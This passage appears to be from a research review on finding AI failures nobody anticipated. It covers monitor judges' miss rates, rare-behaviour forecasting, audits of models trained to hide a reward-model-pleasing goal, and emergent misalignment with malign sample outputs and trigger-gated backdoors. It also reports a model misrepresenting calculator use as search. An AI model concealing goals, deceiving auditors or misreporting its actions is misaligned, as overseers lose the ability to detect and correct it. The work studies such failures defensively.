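Monitors also do worse when nobody can tell them what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured this effect for ten ways a chatbot's answers can covertly steer users, including emotional manipulation, undisclosed product promotion and insecure code. They call these hidden intentions, but such habits can also emerge from training without strategic concealment. To know which answers showed each behaviour, they set up two small language models to show it on certain topics and answer normally otherwise.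 AI judges then read the answers to 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered the behaviour. The judges had a description of the specific behaviour in one condition and only a general instruction to look for manipulation in the other.

Across the ten judges in the main comparison, accuracy averaged 86% with the description and 73% without it, where guessing would give 50%. The judges differed in the kind of mistake they made, as these four show (GPT-5.4 was a later addition):

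| Judge | False alarms, with description | False alarms, without | Misses, with description | Misses, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 3% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 66% | 7% | 2% |

Without a description of the failure to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Given all ten descriptions at once, o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers. A list of known failures therefore helps, but less than knowing which of them to look for. This is firmer evidence for what Redwood Research noticed about AI reviewers in everyday use.

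Half of the answers in this test were manipulative, which made the judges' flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Given a description of excessive refusals and moralising, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases, and 82% of its flags were correct. If only 5% of answers had the problem, Bayes' rule implies that about 19% of its flags would be correct. If one answer in a thousand had it, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

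The manipulation was also blatant and complete within a single answer, so real cases would be harder to spot. But some of the apparent false alarms correctly flagged a different manipulation. Better judges may narrow the gap, although GPT-5.4 missed more cases than GPT-4.1 while raising fewer false alarms. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and the false-alarm rate is 10%, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about a million to one.

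Users' reactions can narrow the search for failures that no one has identified yet. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then decide whether the model had done something wrong. In one, the model had responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows of data. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Doubling the rate helps when failures are common, but if the same factor applied to a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷, it would still appear in only one in five million of these conversations. A failure that pleases the user would probably not appear in them.

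### Kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet

Developers also want to know how many kinds of failure they have not yet seen. Suppose reviewers have sorted 100,000 flagged cases by kind, and 40 kinds have come up exactly once. If they pick one of these cases at random, the chance that no other case is of the same kind is 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. The next case to arrive should have about the same chance of being a new kind, provided it comes from the same source as the others. This method of dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of cases is called the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking Enigma ciphers.

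At 0.04%, reviewers can expect a new kind of failure about once in every 2,500 flagged cases. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same idea to automated software testing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing program, 447 paths through the code had each been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. Twelve hours later, it had fallen below one in a million.

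Böhme points out that the estimate covers only inputs that the tool can generate, just as a net may not trap species smaller than its mesh. For an AI system, the estimate is also limited to failures that a reviewer or monitor would flag. If nobody flags a restaurant booking that went through, the 0.04% doesn't include failures like that of Alice's assistant.

The estimate can be too low even for kinds of failure that reviewers would flag. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested it on word sequences and found that it gave too little probability to sequences that had not yet appeared. The likely reason is that the formula assumes observations are independent, but words tend to occur in clusters. Reports of AI failures also cluster, since one popular prompt can produce thousands of copies of the same failure, leaving fewer kinds that occur exactly once.

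The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the cases. The engineer who decided that Alice's assistant had an outdated list of restaurants would have filed the failure under a familiar kind of error, leaving the count of new kinds unchanged. The estimate doesn't indicate how harmful the next new kind will be.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can estimate how likely a particular behaviour is before it occurs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer even if it refuses the request every time someone tries it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The chance that a query produces the behaviour is the query's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest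 elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues tried to predict how high those probabilities would go as the number of queries grew.

The researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They converted each request's elicitation probability, p, into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ should approach a straight line, aψ + b, as ψ increases. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it.

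In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −ln p by the same factor, where p is the chance that the worst request produces the harmful answer. Suppose that chance is one in a million for the worst of 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The forecast chance is then about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

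The method also worked fairly well for misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing instructions for many jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in less artificial settings.

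They tested increases of up to a thousandfold, and always took the queries for the forecasts and the outcomes from the same source. Later work shows how much the choice of queries can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave rare harmful answers more often. They then corrected for the change. For example, if the altered model was a thousand times as likely to give an answer, they counted each occurrence as a thousandth. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

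Angell and colleagues used this method to compare 309 harmful requests with 25 innocently reworded versions of each. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer who tested only the original wording would have had good reason to think the model safe. But when they sampled a varied 30% of the reworded requests, they could accurately predict how bad the worst of the others would be. So a sample can predict behaviour on new queries if it includes enough of the variation the system will meet.

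For even rarer events, the estimates become unreliable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while a method based on the models' internal activity tended to overestimate the probabilities. Like a clean test record, an estimate of zero does not prove that a model is safe.

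These forecasts all require someone to specify the behaviour in advance, or at least to give a judge criteria for recognising it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for behaviours nobody had specified. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. AI graders counted 20 known types of misbehaviour in the new responses, and a separate automated audit searched for unknown ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

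The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true figure was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and developers most need forecasts for behaviours that change this much.

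Most of the large errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the real software environment closely enough. Changes in what users asked accounted for much less, which is a hopeful sign that future use will resemble current use. But the comparison covered successive versions of the same chatbot, with no sudden change in what the model could do.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind was more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. A kind that common would appear about 20 times on average in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Across 100 million daily responses, a failure just below this limit would still occur nearly 2,900 times. The conclusion also depends on the audit recognising any new kind of failure that appeared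 at least ten times. The only example supporting this is that the audit picked out the browser habit when the team applied it retrospectively to an earlier model.

More data would lower the limit, and Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong. Neither would reveal a flaw that appears only when a model has a new tool or a new kind of task, because the old conversations don't include that tool or task.

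## What other fields learned about harms they had not foreseen

People who expect misalignment to reveal itself before it does serious harm can point to drugs and software, where people find many faults only through use and then fix them. On the other side, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* cites leaded gasoline. Wentworth calls its problems nonobvious and thinks only decades of large-scale use could have exposed them.

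### The hazard that doctors named in advance

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* that before the company sold any, scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to warn it, and the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered the matter carefully but had no experimental data, and sales began in February 1923.

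In October 1924, workers making the concentrated additive at a New Jersey refinery went violently insane, and several died. Midgley told reporters that more than 10,000 filling stations had sold the diluted product for over a year without any reports of harm. But *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted in 1925 that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise poisoning from inhaled lead, because its symptoms differ from those of swallowed lead.

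The Public Health Service held a conference in May 1925 and then appointed a committee, which published its findings in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). At the conference, Henderson estimated that someone who spent ten hours in a busy street would inhale about half a milligram of lead, when a milligram a day was almost certain to cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting the additive in all American gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and wanted proof that this was safe before sales resumed. In a speech a month before the conference, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

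These hypotheses specified a harm, a place and a dose, but the committee found no good grounds for a ban. It acknowledged that it had studied few people over a short time. It warned that widespread use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us" and insisted that the investigation continue. According to Kovarik, independent research instead stalled for about 40 years, while the lead industry paid for studies by Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the company that sold the additive. Henderson had told the conference that the Surgeon General could not ban the fuel or spend money investigating it without an act of Congress.

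Kovarik writes as a critic of the industry, but the committee's warning supports the main point. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the same controversy, also concludes that the dangers were well known and that officials came under pressure to minimise them. People already had the hypothesis, and the failure was mostly a lack of will and authority to act on it.

Wentworth's description fits one part of the harm better. The doctors of 1925 expected recognisable lead poisoning, but the largest harm turned out to be lower IQs. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans had lost 824 million IQ points to lead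 by 2015. Better research in the 1930s might not have found this, since instruments for measuring very small amounts of lead became widely available only around 1970. But researchers did not need to predict lower IQs to measure the lead in city streets and follow the people who breathed it.

Lead pollution also hid its own extent by contaminating the people and samples that researchers used as a baseline. Kehoe looked for men with no known exposure to lead, to compare with exposed workers, and found lead in their urine and stools too. He came to argue that some lead in the body was natural. A Yale colleague of Henderson's told the conference that the men must have absorbed it from gasoline, though Kehoe had chosen a city where he believed nobody had sold leaded gasoline. The geochemist Clair Patterson settled the question of natural levels decades later, while trying to work out the age of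 the Earth. Lead contaminated so many of his samples that he had to develop much stricter laboratory controls, and he then saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. In 1965 he estimated that the northern atmosphere contained 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

Patterson started without a hypothesis about public health. He noticed that his measurements made no sense and had the skill to find out why. Optimists count on this kind of luck, but here it came more than 40 years after leaded gasoline was first sold. American regulators began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce other pollutants. The average lead level in young children's blood then fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre by 1996.

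### Drugs that pass their trials

Thalidomide caused obvious harm before anyone knew the drug was responsible. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. Around 10,000 babies had severe defects, often with hands or feet attached almost directly to the body. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany only in November 1961, after the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the defects.

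Most doctors saw no more than one or two such babies, and no national system collected their reports. Asking mothers only general questions also made the connection easy to miss. About a fifth of the mothers in Lenz's first inquiries mentioned the drug. When he asked about it by name, the figure rose to about half, because many had thought it too harmless to mention. Having a specific hypothesis therefore helped Lenz get more complete records, as well as guiding his search.

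In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept thalidomide off the market without having that hypothesis. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. When British doctors reported nerve damage in adults, she asked the manufacturer to show that the drug would not harm a fetus. Her suspicion was only general, far less specific than Henderson and Aub's, but unlike them she had the power to withhold approval.

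Drug trials have improved a great deal since then, but they still miss harms. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 has an 18% chance of including even one case. A six-month trial also can't show a harm that takes a year to develop.

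*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a safety event, which meant a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so doctors could usually keep prescribing the drug with more care. This is fairly encouraging for people who expect misalignment to reveal itself before it does serious harm, although regulators' actions don't measure how many patients the drugs had already harmed. Some of the events may also have confirmed risks that people already suspected.

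The measured delay depends on how long researchers follow the drugs, because a median can include only the harms found so far. *Postmarket Safety Events* had a median follow-up of 11.7 years. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, allowed for 25 years of follow-up, and half of its new boxed warnings took more than seven years to appear. In *Postmarket Safety Events*, drugs that the FDA approved by a faster route on less evidence had about twice the rate of safety events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at a separate group of 52 cancer drugs approved this way and found later safety actions for 36, with a median delay of 2.2 years. That count includes milder label changes, so it is not directly comparable with *Postmarket Safety Events*.

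### Finding a side effect that nobody predicted

After thalidomide, many countries set up systems through which doctors could report suspected side effects. Their databases now hold millions of reports, and regulators search them by a method called disproportionality analysis. For each pair of a drug and a reaction, a computer sorts the reports into four groups. These numbers are invented:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
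|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 | 190 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 998,000 |

Liver failure makes up 10 of the new drug's 200 reports, or 5%. For all other drugs it makes up 2,000 of a million, or 0.2%. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 25. If the new drug were like the others, its 200 reports would include 0.4 cases of liver failure on average, so ten is a strong signal. A common rule flags a drug-reaction pair when the ratio is at least two, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests chance is unlikely to explain the result.

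Nobody has to suspect beforehand that this drug harms the liver. The computer can make the same comparison for all 50 million pairs of 5,000 drugs and 10,000 reactions, and pass the most unusual ones to a doctor, who then has specific hypotheses to test. The critics' claim that people can't search for a failure they haven't thought of is therefore too strong. People only need to notice something wrong and report it under an existing heading.

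The method has limits. It can't show how common a reaction is, because the database doesn't include patients who had no reaction. A news story about a drug can also produce a burst of reports. The method works best for reactions that are otherwise rare. Doctors have little reason to report a heart attack in an elderly patient as a side effect, since so many elderly people have them anyway. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market for five years before a randomised trial led its maker to withdraw it in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. If every drug in the database caused liver failure equally often, the ratio would be one for all of them. Kehoe had the same problem with his comparison group. An AI developer that compares complaints about one of its models with complaints about the rest would likewise miss a flaw they all share.

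### Faults that take 5,000 years to appear

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied the faults customers had reported in nine of the company's large programs. Adams estimated how long a single customer would have to run a program, on average, before encountering each fault. For about a third of the faults, the estimate was around 5,000 years. Fewer than 2% would appear within about five years, but these caused a large share of the failures customers experienced.

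A tester who ran such a program for ten years would have a 0.2% chance of encountering any particular fault that occurs, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. With 10,000 customers, the same fault would appear about twice a year. As with rare chatbot failures, wide use reveals faults that testing would almost certainly miss, but only when the program fails for a customer.

Finding and fixing a rare fault doesn't make the program much more reliable, either. If it has 300 faults of this kind, a customer will run into one of them about every 17 years, and repairing one removes a three-hundredth of the problem. Adams advised against giving every customer every repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the one it removes. A program with many rare flaws can therefore go through many successful fixes and become hardly any safer.

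### What people miss while looking for something else

More users and better records help only if somebody notices the evidence they provide. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for small lung nodules in CT scans and put a picture of a gorilla in the last one. The gorilla was 48 times the size of a typical nodule, yet 83% of the radiologists didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

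Radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla in a scan, so *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the gorilla test with an abnormality they should report. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across. Two thirds missed the tumour. They were no less experienced than those who saw it and no worse at finding nodules.

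A second group of 30 radiologists received a checklist of five abnormalities, including a breast mass, and only one radiologist missed the tumour. That group looked at two scans instead of seven and didn't have to mark nodules, so the lighter work may explain some of the difference. Neither group's task was simply to say whether anything looked wrong.

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, did include such a condition. They gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what the data showed. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed it, compared with 5 of the 14 without.

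The experiment had only 33 students, so it is weak evidence. A reanalysis in Bayesian Spectacles, *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, found the result about six times as likely if hypotheses hinder discovery as if they make no difference, and calls this modest evidence. *The data-hypothesis relationship* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021) objects that nobody explores data without expectations, and that a gorilla, unlike a scientific discovery, is instantly recognisable. *The data-hypothesis conversation* (Yanai and Lercher, 2021) replies that background knowledge is different from a hypothesis under test, and that the gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data.

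The students could test their hypotheses without plotting the data, and many never plotted it. Similarly, a tester measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests can count the refusals automatically and never read a conversation. A specific hypothesis helps a great deal when it is right, as the checklist suggests, but people testing a wrong one may notice less than people with no hypothesis. Developers therefore have reason to pay some people to read conversations without looking for a particular failure.

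They also have reason to use several readers. If two thirds of radiologists miss a tumour, the chance that ten chosen at random all miss it is about 2%. Ten copies of the same AI reviewer offer much less protection, because they tend to miss the same things.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

AI developers have some advantages over drug regulators. A popular chatbot can accumulate more use in a day than most drugs do in a year, so failures with common triggers appear quickly. Developers can also store whole conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong, and so calculate how often a failure occurs instead of relying on voluntary reports. But a stored conversation, like a clinical trial, doesn't record harm that develops after it ends, such as the effect of bad advice a year later. Having more users doesn't make such harm develop faster, and the developer will learn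 of it only if someone traces it back to the chatbot.

A drug also stays the same, so doctors who prescribe it in its tenth year can rely on nine years of evidence about the same molecule. A company that replaces its AI model every six months will have released eight successors in 4.2 years, the typical time before a drug's first warning. Evidence about an old model may still apply if the new one has the same flaw, but someone has to check. If the company asks the same questions of each new model and sorts reports into the same categories, it can at least see which complaints persist.

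Copies of an AI model are more alike than patients are, so a single failure is more informative. What one copy does in a situation, the others will probably do too, and the developer can withdraw or repair all of them at once. But they can also all fail at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Wide use gave no earlier warning because every machine received the fault at almost the same moment. A change in the world can also expose a long-standing flaw in every copy at once. When restaurants closed for the pandemic, a million assistants like Alice's would have started to fail in the same week, after years without any sign of a problem.

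## Experiments in finding a flaw that nobody has named

In two experiments, researchers planted flaws in AI models for others to find. An alignment audit is an investigation meant to uncover a model's hidden or unintended behaviours and goals.

### A planted goal and four teams of auditors

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a goal that no developer would want. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judges and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained the chatbot on made-up blog posts and academic papers describing these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, and new ones that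 the researchers introduced later. The behaviors that exploit these mistakes have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly give them high scores, so the chatbot had apparently acquired the general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

At first the chatbot readily admitted this. That would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained it never to admit the reason for its habits. This makes it harder to audit than a model with an ordinary non-deceptive flaw, which might reveal the flaw if asked directly.

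Four teams then began an open-ended investigation of the chatbot, three of them with access to its training data. Later, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 habits and asked what caused it and what else the chatbot did for the same reason.

The teams soon noticed oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When asked, the chatbot said vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some auditors used prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model continue. When they began a private note as the chatbot, it sometimes continued with a reminder to itself not to mention reward models.

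All three teams with the training data identified the goal and the 52 mistakes, and the team without the data failed. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the teams broke through when they found the few documents that described the mistakes. One researcher on the fastest team found them in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into interpretable patterns called features. The team gave the chatbot the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that the sentence activated until one led to the documents. The researchers later learned that a search engine that matches texts by meaning could find the documents equally well from the same sentence.

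So a very general hypothesis was enough, but only because the training data contained a written description of the flaw, which is rare for accidental flaws. Sam Marks also acknowledged in a comment that the documents may have made the chatbot more likely to reveal its flaw. When the researchers let it write freely from an empty prompt, it mentioned the invented mistakes 2.4% of the time. Marks expects the rate would have been close to zero if they had mixed the documents into the chatbot's original training data.

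One of the follow-up tests is more relevant to real audits because it started from an odd behaviour. Searching the training data for text resembling a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes. But some features about reward models' mistakes were active while the chatbot was writing such a recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the chatbot to add the chocolate.

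### Fifty-six models with planted habits

Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models and had an AI agent do the auditing, so that they could repeat each audit 16 times. Each model had one of 14 habits. Some habits, such as flattering the user, showed in almost every response, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, showed only in a particular setting.

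The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most audits it had one additional tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. These are the average success rates over all 56 models for some of the tools:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
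| User sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of taking part in a conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. The helper is a second AI that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Without the helper, text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no more useful than chat alone. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

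User sampling worked especially well for finding the model that was lenient with Anthropic's staff. With chat alone, the agent rarely found this leniency because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model wrote messages as a user, it often introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the leniency in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

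Here the auditor was able to get a specific hypothesis from the model's own output because Anthropic researchers appeared in the training data. In CoinRun, by contrast, the failure depended on something the training data left out. The agent had only seen coins at the end of a level, so it had learned nothing about coins elsewhere that an auditor could extract.

### Why the training method mattered

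The researchers taught each habit to some models through 40,000 documents describing it and to others through 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder method that showed them good answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

The agent succeeded most often with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. Its success rate with them averaged 51.3% across the tools. With models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it averaged 22.2%. For this second group, nine of the twelve additional tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

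Most real flaws probably resemble the habits that models learned from conversations, because ordinary training rewards or demonstrates behaviour more often than it describes it. But a model with a non-deceptive flaw won't have been trained not to confess, which makes it easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to get models to confess before that training. Models that had learned from documents did so about 51% of the time, and those that had learned from conversations only about 9%. So a model usually won't confess to a habit it learned from examples, even if nobody has trained it not to. Asking is still worthwhile, because asking a hundred times takes little effort.

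Some of the agent's failures came from misleading suggestions. The other auditing program in the table, Petri, puts a model through prepared scenarios, many of them about sabotage. With access to Petri's summaries, the agent identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but it identified the habit of withholding information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They had the same trouble as the students who missed the gorilla while testing hypotheses.

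Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misunderstood it. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. In terms of the steps to discovery, the failure was recorded and noticed but not understood.

### What planted flaws can't show

The auditors in both experiments had good reason to keep looking because they knew, or had been led to expect, that something was wrong. A developer with a real model has to decide when to stop. The agent could make ten guesses each time. All 56 models had flaws, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a flaw in a sound model, which matters most when flaws are rare.

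Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw and an auditor never reports a flaw in a sound one. If the auditor finds 35.5% of flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 50% to 39%. At 58%, the best tool's success rate, the chance falls to 30%. A clean audit is therefore some reassurance, but not much, and it would be less if the auditor sometimes raised false alarms.

Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas an accidental flaw may be more spread out. But a stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might make better use of the same tools.

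### A flaw that researchers found by accident

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, discovered a flaw that nobody had planted. They were studying whether language models can describe habits they have learned. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. One model fine-tuned to take risks described its approach to decisions as "bold".

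Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team then trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. When the team then asked how well aligned it was, it gave itself 40. Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give.

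The team next tried innocuous questions. The model replied that AI should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malign answers about 20% of the time on a selection of such questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

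The researchers' first specific hypothesis, that the model would help with dangerous requests, was wrong. Unlike a model whose safeguards had been removed, it still refused most harmful requests (Evans, 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*). A tester who counted refusals would have seen little wrong with it. The useful clue came from a very general question about alignment, which the model answered fairly honestly.

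Before publishing, the team also gave other researchers, who didn't know the results, a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*, says these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

After publication, several people said the result was obvious. The post argues that most of them were misremembering what they had thought before. One commenter claimed to have predicted it, but had made only the general prediction that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. The commenter was still surprised by the result. Even Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted it.

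This is good evidence for the critics' claim that experts can fail to anticipate a flaw, but optimists can point out that the flaw was easy to notice. If a model gives malign answers to 5.9% of ordinary questions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of its first 50 answers will be malign. Users who got advice about antifreeze would complain even if they had no theory of misalignment.

A company that used such a model only to write code might learn of the problem much later, because nobody would ask it for philosophical thoughts. The researchers also made a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. It gave malign answers to other questions only when they contained the trigger too, so users who never typed it would have seen a normal chatbot.

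### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Researchers quickly proposed explanations for the malign answers, but only after seeing them. Evans suggests that an aligned assistant is unlikely to write insecure code for an unsuspecting user, while a malicious one might well do so. Training on such code can therefore make the assistant a little more malicious at each step, and no examples counteract the change. OpenAI's researchers found that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model had already learned from its original data. Evans ended a talk in April 2025 by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour instead of discovering it by accident.

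Later results suggest that this is difficult. Removing malicious examples from the training data may not avoid the problem, because *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports a similar effect from data with no malicious content. Models trained on statements of aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.88% of their coherent responses, and models trained on scatological preferences did so in 4.52%. The rate in an earlier experiment with deliberately bad code was 4.01%.

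The effect also varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models. Stopping training earlier usually prevented it and preserved more than 90% of the improvement on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor features of the training data could make a large difference. In one experiment, a few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the responses.

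Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to a test question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be after the training. A tester would already need to have the right questions to use this method.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters could predict the failures that training would cause. They trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, became more common. Forecasters had to estimate the chance of each failure before the training. They were scored mainly on how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure later appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

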